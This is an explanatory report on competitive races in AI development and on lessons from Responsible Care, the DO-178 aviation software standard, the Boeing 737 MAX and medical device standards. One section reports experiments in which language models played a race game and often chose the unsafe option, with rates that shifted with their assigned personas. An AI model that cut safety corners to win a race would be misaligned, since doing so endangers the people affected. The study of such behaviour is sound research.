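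This works only if punishment is effective. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers committed to safety and then broke the commitment. Results were also weaker in the middle range when an institution took away only 0.5 of a cheat's speed, instead of 1. Real companies have few ways to slow a rival directly. Han and colleagues suggest damaging its public reputation or using a legal contract, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree among themselves.

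Over-regulation occurs when developers cannot opt out. If an institution punishes every unsafe developer, or rivals can do so with little loss to themselves, developers act safely even when the risk is so low that they would all earn more by acting unsafely. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk exceeds the right threshold, but it would have to know the risk in advance, and the risks of a new technology often become clear only after wide use. A voluntary commitment avoids this problem because developers choose whether to join based on whether the risk makes it worthwhile for them.

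That argument depends on how welfare is defined, and the 2021 model, like the earlier one, counts only what developers earn. A developer that stays out of the agreement because the risk to itself is low may still impose a serious risk on others, and the freedom to opt out would protect that behaviour. So the paper makes a reasonable case that voluntary commitments can stop rivals from harming one another, but a much weaker case that compulsory rules would be excessive.

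The paper also compares AI with vaccines. A vaccine developer may be tempted to cut corners in a trial, but it can't sell the vaccine until an authority has seen evidence of safety and approved it. An AI developer can usually release its model without approval. In the calculation above, a vaccine developer that is refused approval loses all of the winnings, and detection depends less on luck because the developer has to apply before selling anything.

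### People playing the race

Models rely on assumptions about how developers respond to incentives. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put people in the developers' position. It recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant.

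In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points in the round itself: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

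Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose unsafe about 56% of the time. In a 10% group that the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. Under the 2019 thresholds, 60% lies inside the range where rivals cut tests against their own interest and 90% lies above it, so the theory would predict a clear difference. The comparison is only approximate, because the prize in the experiment was smaller relative to the income from each round. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

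The researchers then looked for other patterns. In a roughly level race, if a player had chosen safe the round before, the odds of that player choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. This fits the idea that cutting corners spreads from one competitor to the next. In a different, preplanned regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

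The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that estimated one effect of race position for all situations, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, possibly because playing unsafe is how players get ahead.

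The experiment also can't show that competition caused unsafe play, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed alone. The participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds, with no board, safety team or customers to answer to. The experiment does show that a large personal risk may not be enough to make people careful while they are racing.

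### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Human players averaged 56% over the same rounds, but they differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did.

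These figures are weak evidence of how a company would behave. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it could recall the rules 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make a plausible series of choices without keeping track of the game. The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. Among models given a full set of personas, switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

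The study also tested races with more than two players, where the 2019 model predicts more unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of having more players.

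Neither experiment tested commitments. Players could not sign a promise, inspect a rival's safety work or lose anything for breaking an agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring and transparency to future work. It would be easy to extend their design so that some pairs promise to play safe before the first round, and some of those pairs lose part of the prize if they break the promise. Comparing both groups with pairs that made no promise would separate the effect of promising from the effect of the penalty.

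### Free-riding on a shared reputation

In the race models, a company cuts its tests to win. A voluntary standard creates another temptation, free-riding, which would exist even without a race. The public tends to judge an industry as a whole, so a company can enjoy the reputation that a common standard brings without following it.

The temptation to cut testing grows with the number of companies in an industry. Suppose careful testing costs a company 10 and produces a reputational benefit worth 30, shared equally across the industry. With two companies, each gets back 15 from its own testing, which is more than it spent. With five, each gets back only 6. All five would be better off if everyone tested than if no one did, since each would receive 30 for a cost of 10, but each would do even better by letting the other four test. This example leaves out the company's own reputation. If customers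 can tell which companies are careful, more of the benefit goes to the company that did the testing.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also observes that the industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. He identifies two related problems. One is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining a respectable scheme. The other is moral hazard, in which companies relax their efforts after joining because nobody can see what they do. Both would make membership a poor sign of good conduct.

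### Responsible Care

One way to check whether this happens is to look at Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 in response to the public's low opinion of the industry. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, describes it as a sophisticated scheme meant to reduce accidents and pollution, rebuild the industry's credibility and involve local communities. He also finds that it suffers from collective action problems, in which members acting in their own interest undermine the interests of the group.

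The association required its members to adopt the code, but companies could choose whether to belong. Nash, who surveys environmental codes in American industry, points out that non-members can still enjoy many of an association's benefits, including the results of its lobbying. Associations impose such codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, a description that fits AI reasonably well.

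Some chemical companies joined the programme and others did not, so King and Lenox could compare the two groups in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to put companies under pressure to conform and gradually make good practice normal. Critics expected members to take advantage of one another unless the scheme punished them for breaking its rules. The evidence favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful scheme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

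Later econometric work on Responsible Care compared air pollution, weighted by toxicity, from plants owned by participating and non-participating companies. In several versions of the analysis, participants' plants increased their pollution intensity by 7% to 9% relative to the others. Across all plants, the same measure was falling by an average of 6% a year, so the gap equals 14 to 18 months of average improvement. At the time, the programme had no independent certification and no penalties for members that fell short.

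This is stronger evidence than a count of signatories or a comparison of companies before and after they joined. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might have credited the code.

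The comparison has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and those with the dirtiest or most visible plants may have had the most reason to. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as plant size, but not for everything that led a company to join. Non-members may also have copied the code or responded to the expectations it created, in which case comparing the two groups would leave out some of the programme's benefits. Air pollution is also only one of the things the code was meant to improve. A company could have become better at preventing accidents without reducing its emissions.

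The industry replied that Responsible Care had changed. By 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle, the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security requirements with third-party verification. The industry also pointed out that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. That recognition is not evidence of lower pollution, and the new system doesn't change how the old one performed. But outside verification, even if only for security, addresses one of the faults the research had found.

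An AI company may have more to gain by breaking a shared standard than a chemical company had under Responsible Care, because chemical companies were not competing for a single large prize. But a handful of frontier AI developers can watch one another more easily than companies in a large industry can. Researchers also had pollution figures for both members and non-members of Responsible Care, while AI companies publish too little about how long they spend on safety testing for anyone to repeat the comparison yet.

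## The DO-178 standard for aviation software

Like Responsible Care, which started without certification or penalties, aviation's DO-178 software standard is voluntary. But manufacturers can use it to show that their software meets the requirements for a certificate that every airliner needs.

### How industry and regulators wrote it

Manufacturers began putting software into aircraft systems in the 1970s. By the end of the decade, regulators needed industry-accepted guidance for judging whether that software was safe to fly, according to Aviation Today (2005). RTCA, a non-profit body in which companies and government agencies write aviation standards together, set up a committee to draft the guidance.

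RTCA published the first version of DO-178 in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. DO-178B followed in December 1992 after about three years of work. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, by the NASA researcher Holloway, recounts that DO-178B was a complete rewrite and introduced the five software levels still in use. The committee for DO-178C first met in 2005 and finished in November 2011. It was told to keep the new version compatible with the old one where possible, so most of the changes are corrections, clarifications and supplements on newer programming methods. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the equivalent standard as ED-12.

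Nineteen years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls the updating process "rather ponderous" but thinks it can keep pace, because aircraft designs change in generations 10 or 20 years apart. Frontier AI models are released much more often, so a standard that took as long to revise would soon be out of date.

### A voluntary standard for a compulsory certificate

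In the United States, a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can enter service. The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. In its current guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (AC 20-115D, 2017), the FAA recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means of compliance. The guidance is not mandatory, but a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

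Companies can propose an alternative to DO-178. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) covers this option. In Europe, an alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and the regulator must approve it for each product, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

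In practice, the alternatives are hard to use. DO-178B allows a company to meet an objective by a different method if the method serves the same intent, but Rushby points out that the standard rarely states that intent. A company that invents its own method therefore has to guess what the regulator will accept, which it would already know if it followed DO-178. According to Holloway, DO-178B was the main route to approval for about two decades.

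Refusing the certificate has the same force as refusing to approve a vaccine, since an airliner can't earn anything from passenger service without it.

### From hazard to software level

Before anyone applies DO-178, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed or did something unintended. The worst outcome determines the software level, from A to E. For each level of DO-178B, the table gives the number of objectives and the type of test coverage, which is explained below.

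| Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 | Modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 | Decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 | Statement |
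| Minor | No figure | D | 28 | None |
| No effect | No figure | E | 0 | None |

Rushby shows where the figure for catastrophic failures could come from. Suppose an airline fleet has 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures each, there are 100 such failures. To expect no more than about one disaster in the life of the fleet, each type of failure must occur no more than once in a billion hours.

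DO-178 relies on evidence of careful work because nobody can test software for a billion hours before selling it. Its objectives include planning, reviewing requirements, tracing each requirement to the code and testing the result. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. DO-178B requires this independence for 25 objectives at Level A, 14 at Level B and 2 at each of Levels C and D.

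Developers can choose how to meet the objectives. Holloway writes that this flexibility may surprise people who know the standard only from academic criticism.

### Measuring whether testing is complete

Testers first write tests from the software's requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that this coverage gives developers and auditors a criterion for when to stop testing.

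At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

For example, suppose an autopilot should disconnect if the pilot presses a button or if a sensor fails. Three tests are enough for MC/DC:

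| Test | Button pressed | Sensor failed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Disconnect |
| 2 | No | Yes | Disconnect |
| 3 | No | No | Stay connected |

Tests 1 and 3 would satisfy Level B, because they produce both outcomes of the decision. But if the programmer had forgotten the sensor, the code would still pass both tests, while test 2 would expose the mistake. Comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the effect of the button alone, and comparing tests 2 and 3 shows the effect of the sensor alone.

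A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite software from five airborne units in which about four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition and only two had 36 or more.

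MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer had written "button or sensor, but not both", all three tests would give the correct result. Only a fourth test, with the button pressed and the sensor failed, would reveal the fault. Holloway describes the criterion as a compromise, because the committee wanted to explore all the logic in Level A software but doing so is impossible.

Testers also can't reach the coverage target by writing tests to match the code, because the tests have to come from the requirements. If some code remains untested, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

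AI developers can't directly copy this measure. A language model has no complete list of requirements, and its behaviour doesn't come from written decisions that testers can count. Developers could still adopt the underlying idea of agreeing before testing on what evidence would be enough.

### Who checks the work

A company begins by giving the certification office a plan for how it will meet the objectives. Reviewers usually examine the project in four stages: the plans, the requirements and code, the tests and their coverage, and the completed evidence. The FAA can ask for any of the data during the project. Because reviewers see the plans before the tests, a company that cut testing late in the project would have to depart from an agreed plan.

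The FAA has long relied on designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but manufacturers often employ, to do some of this reviewing. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but he gives two arguments for it: the representatives know their own systems better than outsiders could, and they provide many more people for the work. METR's researchers at OpenAI had less formal power than these representatives.

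Companies were not entirely happy with this system either. Participants in two FAA-sponsored workshops in 1998 complained that certification offices interpreted the rules inconsistently and that the system of representatives was inefficient and uneven (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, 1999). If one office accepts less evidence than another, competitors don't have to meet quite the same requirements.

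### What this does to a schedule

Under DO-178, testing ends when the developer has met the objectives for its software level. A manager with a launch date can add staff, buy better tools or remove features, but an earlier date doesn't reduce the evidence reviewers expect. Rivals need the same kind of certificate, so a company that skips tests may reach the market later than one that runs them.

Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* lists several ways a software standard might work. One is that developers follow better practices because an assessor could refuse to certify the product. On this view, the technical rules don't have to be especially good, provided assessors can recognise unsafe systems and have the power to stop them. The benefit comes largely from the certifier's power, and a voluntary AI standard would not gain that power by copying DO-178's objectives.

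Competition still gives companies a reason to save time, and they can do so without breaking the standard, most obviously through a lower hazard rating. Moving software from Level C to Level D cuts the objectives from 57 to 28 and removes the need to measure code coverage. Moving from Level A to Level B removes only one objective, but that objective requires MC/DC.

The FAA also lets a manufacturer carry over the approval of unmodified software if the software's level and service history are acceptable. Companies with established DO-178B processes can use them for new projects under certain conditions. This is reasonable, since years of safe use are evidence of safety, but it also makes adapting an old design more attractive than starting again.

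Companies don't publish the internal data that would show whether DO-178 lengthened their testing, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from what they say about the standard's cost.

### What it costs

The FAA received many complaints that software approval took too much time and money, so it commissioned an independent team to investigate. Workshop participants raised more than 200 concerns. The team then surveyed more than 400 people who worked with DO-178B, and 300 replied. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in the survey believed MC/DC was difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

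These are opinions from companies with an interest in cheaper approval, and the team could not draw a random sample because there was no public list of such developers. Even so, the complaints suggest that DO-178 required work that many companies would not otherwise have done, because a standard that described their existing practice would have been cheap to follow. The extra work may have included paperwork of little value as well as useful tests. One complaint was that the benefit of some required activities was unclear.

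In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, the consultant Hilderman (2014) estimates that certification costs increase by 20% to 40% under DO-178B. His estimate isn't independent, and it covers money but not time. Rushby gives no figure but concludes that the standard removes programming defects "at great cost".

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is more critical of certification in general. It finds that software certification schemes have a mixed record, and that some are largely ineffective and some are counterproductive. It also finds that developers of highly dependable software do far more reviews, documentation and testing than ordinary developers, but use much the same underlying methods. More testing is therefore not always enough, even when a standard gets companies to do it.

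### The safety record

When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Crashes in which disoriented crews flew a working aircraft into the ground had once caused half of all aviation deaths, but software-based systems that warn pilots of approaching terrain had largely eliminated them.

In August 2005, the pilot of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur received warnings that the plane was both going too fast and close to stalling. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet against his intentions before he returned safely to Perth. The National Research Council traces the incident to a failed sensor and to software that, after a restart, didn't recheck whether the sensor was working.

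Rushby finds that essentially all the known flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that DO-178 is effective at making software meet its requirements. It does not ensure that the requirements themselves are safe, because engineers are supposed to establish those before they apply the standard. Holloway explains that DO-178C deliberately leaves out system safety analysis, on the assumption that somebody else has done it properly.

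How much DO-178 has contributed to aviation's safety record is uncertain. Holloway regarded the evidence of its success as "quite strong", but Graydon and Holloway later called the argument from aviation's history unconvincing. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe aircraft, in which case their care would explain the record. Participants at a 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Nobody has properly measured the link between compliance and safety, partly because assessors differ in strictness and serious failures are rare.

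Rushby lists other possible causes. Only a few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety. Investigators study every accident, and the industry uses their findings. Boeing and Airbus also used to supervise their suppliers closely, although Rushby worries that outsourcing has weakened that supervision.

He also tries to estimate how much assurance DO-178B provides. Software with no dangerous faults will never cause a safety failure, so:

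P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Aircraft certification formally assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the probability of failure given imperfection to 1. For Level A software to meet the target of 10⁻⁹, the chance that it is imperfect would then have to be equally small, which Rushby doubts. Known incidents suggest a failure rate nearer 10⁻⁷, and the extensive tests of complete aircraft may reduce the probability that imperfect software fails to about 10⁻³. The standard itself would then account for a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and the calculation simplifies by treating failures per hour and failures per use as the same. But it shows that a much weaker standard is compatible with the same safety record if other tests and safeguards provide the rest of the reduction in risk.

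### The Boeing 737 MAX

The arrangement came under severe competitive pressure with the 737 MAX. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its popular short-haul jet. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the MAX, an updated 737 with new engines. According to the September 2020 final report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to try to cut costs and protect the schedule.

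Boeing also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down any differences between the MAX and earlier 737s.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, a software function that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed and killed 157 people.

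Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced a faulty sensor and the many alerts it would set off. The crews in both accidents had to deal with those alerts while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

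Boeing had evidence against the assumption. According to the House committee, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the FAA this information. In 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speed, without adequately reassessing the danger.

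Under DO-178, a major rating requires Level C. A higher software level alone would probably not have prevented the crashes, because more thorough tests would have checked the code against the same requirements, and MCAS met those requirements. The rating mattered more for the design of the aircraft. Rushby notes that the safety rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor.

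One related fault, however, was the kind that DO-178's checks against requirements are supposed to catch before delivery. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the software had not met requirements and that its engineers had discovered this in 2017. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because the alert might have helped maintenance staff identify the faulty sensor.

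The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also describes a 2013 plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

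The committee's majority staff wrote the report for a political body, but it draws on internal company records, and accident investigators reached similar conclusions about the hazard assessment. Most of the failures occurred in decisions made before the software tests that DO-178 required, when Boeing's own assumptions determined what the FAA saw and how dangerous a malfunction appeared. The evidence doesn't show that Boeing cut those tests to beat Airbus.

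### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It restored the FAA's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates the approval of critical design features, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond, like the one behind the MCAS rating.

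Changing the rules did not immediately remove the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to make interference less likely, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members.

The FAA has kept the system but changed how much authority it delegates to Boeing. In 2019, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In 2025, it renewed the company's wider delegated authority for three years, until 2028. That September, it also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing them in alternate weeks.

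## Standards for medical device software

The United States and the European Union expect makers of medical device software to follow many of the same standards, but different organisations check their work. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, reviews devices and inspects factories. In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices hire a private certifier. Where similar standards produce different results, this difference in who checks the work is one possible reason.

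### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients in the US and Canada massive overdoses. At least three died of their injuries. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that stopped the machine from firing a dangerous beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, some of it carried over from the earlier machines.

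One fault appeared only when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire the powerful beam meant for X-rays without the metal parts that normally absorb most of it. A tester who typed slowly could have used the machine for months without seeing the fault. An older model had the same fault, but its interlocks had prevented injuries.

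AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out programming errors because the company assumed testing had removed them. AECL had done little testing of the software separately from the hardware, and it initially told hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose. There is no sign that AECL cut its tests to beat a competitor. It failed to treat software as a possible source of harm, and it had no established standard for medical software to follow.

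### What the three main standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 14971, its standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in 2000. The standard defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt somebody, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimates the risk of each. It then reduces any unacceptable risk, preferably by changing the design. If that isn't possible, it adds a protective measure such as an alarm, and it relies on warnings in the manual only as a last resort. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has to collect reports from users and revise its estimates.

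ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as AI companies do in their safety frameworks. But a device manufacturer may have to defend those criteria to a regulator or certifier.

IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006, covers the software itself. It sorts software into three safety classes by the worst harm the software could contribute to. The table follows the standard as amended in 2015.

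| Class | Worst harm | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | A plan, written requirements, tests of the complete software and release records |
| B | Non-serious injury | The work for Class A, plus a software architecture, checks of each unit and tests of how the units work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The work for Class B, plus a detailed design of every unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

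The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate because a fault appears whenever the right conditions occur, and nobody knows in advance how often they will. Manufacturers following the standard must therefore assume that the software will fail and consider what would happen next. Aircraft certification uses a similar assumption.

Software can go into a lower class if something outside it, such as a separate hardware cut-off, prevents the harm. This rewards manufacturers for including the kind of interlock that AECL removed, but it also gives a company in a hurry a reason to exaggerate how well its cut-off works. Unlike DO-178, IEC 62304 doesn't specify how much of the code the tests must exercise, so companies and reviewers have more discretion over when testing is complete.

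ISO 13485 applies to the whole company. It requires documented procedures for designing products, choosing suppliers, handling complaints and correcting faults. A manager can still drop a test, but doing so leaves a gap in records that an auditor can inspect.

### How voluntary standards gain legal force

Since 1997, American law has let the FDA recognise standards written by outside bodies. A manufacturer can submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets a recognised standard, in place of some of the evidence. The FDA can still ask for that evidence. Falsifying a declaration is illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize a device that doesn't meet the standard its manufacturer declared.

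The European Commission lists approved standards, called harmonised standards, in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the device meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The EU listed ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 under its current device law in 2022. It had listed IEC 62304 under the previous law but not yet under the current one, although certifiers still generally expected manufacturers to follow it.

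Companies in the United States and Europe can use a method other than the standards, but they have to justify it. The standards are therefore one means of compliance, as DO-178 is for aircraft software.

ISO 13485 has since become compulsory in the US. The FDA has had its own quality system rule since 1978 and rewrote it in 1996 to bring it closer to ISO's standards. On 2 February 2026, it made the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 part of that rule, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The rule applies to companies that make finished devices for the American market, apart from some exempt types. If the standard conflicts with US device law, the law prevails. The FDA also adopted a new inspection procedure that day.

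This change probably had little effect on how much companies test. Foley Hoag's *In Search of Harmonization* (2024) quotes the FDA's view that ISO's requirements were "substantially similar" to those of the old rule. One difference is that the new rule specifically requires risk management. Comparing testing before and after February 2026 would measure only the effect of such differences.

### An infusion pump from hazard to approval

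An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a nurse enters 10 millilitres an hour, but the software registers the zero twice and sets the rate to 100. A 50-millilitre supply meant to last five hours would run out in 30 minutes. This fault, called key bounce, has occurred in real pumps.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer of an infusion pump lists among the possible causes of an overdose an extra zero entered when the keypad registers one press twice. If the drug is a strong painkiller, an overdose could stop the patient's breathing, so the software that sets the rate belongs in Class C of IEC 62304 unless something outside the software reliably prevents the harm. The manufacturer might program the keypad to ignore a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds, or add a separate circuit that stops the motor if the drug flows too fast. It could also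 instruct nurses to check the screen, but that would be the weakest of the three remedies.

Under IEC 62304, the developers write each software remedy as a requirement and test it. They send signals just inside and just outside the 50-millisecond limit, and check that a fast typist can still enter 100 on purpose. They keep a record that links the hazard to the requirement and the test result. ISO 13485 adds procedures for approving the design, checking the keypad supplier and handling complaints. If a hospital later reports an extra zero, the company has to investigate and revisit its risk estimate.

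In the US, infusion pumps usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The application can include declarations of conformity to IEC 62304 and ISO 14971. In the EU, a certifier audits the company's quality system and examines technical documents before the company can sell the pump.

A company racing a rival could still skip some tests and declare that its device conforms to a standard. The FDA doesn't normally repeat the tests, so it might not find out until a device fails. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Software defects were among the causes. In 2010, the FDA began asking pump makers for more evidence, including a structured argument, supported by test results, that each new pump was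 safe.

### Approval times and published guidelines

Few studies measure how long device makers spend on tests. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers 27 innovative devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and August 2013. Their main clinical trials lasted a median of three years, ranging from three months to about seven years. These were trials on patients rather than software tests, and the study has no comparison group of companies that could sell without approval.

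Researchers know more about what happens after a company submits its evidence. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The first device in a product category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the second. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures. It also estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market.

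In Stern's study of heart devices, the first device in a new product category waited about five to seven months longer, even after she accounted for whether the FDA already knew the underlying technology. New technology is therefore a less likely reason for the delay than uncertainty, among both companies and reviewers, about exactly what evidence would be enough.

Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published four guidance documents that explained how it would evaluate certain heart devices. Stern compared average approval times before and after.

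| Type of device | Before guidance, months | After guidance, months |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 | 9.4 |

The averages cover 64 devices, and companies submitted only 15 of them after the guidance. Stern also matched each device with two similar ones from categories that never received guidance. In this more cautious comparison, the estimated reduction was 6.1 months, or 41%.

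The FDA wrote these documents, so they were not voluntary industry standards. However, a standard can also specify in advance what evidence is enough. A company that knows which tests the reviewers want can run them once, instead of submitting its results and then learning that it needs another trial. Clear requirements could therefore get a product to market sooner without reducing testing, so a company with a close rival would lose less time by testing carefully.

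This explanation isn't certain, because the FDA may have written guidance once it understood a type of device well enough to review it faster anyway, and matching can't rule that out. The times also cover only the period from application to approval, so they don't show whether companies tested for longer beforehand.

When a pioneer works out with the FDA how to evaluate a new kind of device, its rivals can get approval more easily, which is another form of free-riding. Small, privately owned heart device companies made up 7% to 17% of pioneers, depending on the definition, and 14% to 23% of the companies that followed. But being first was still valuable, since pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years.

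### How companies respond to rivals' recalls

Device makers still compete under approval rules and standards. When a company recalls a device, its rivals have a chance to win customers. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, combined FDA recall records with 16,456 applications for 510(k) clearance between 2003 and 2015. On average, a company applied to clear a new product about every 160 days.

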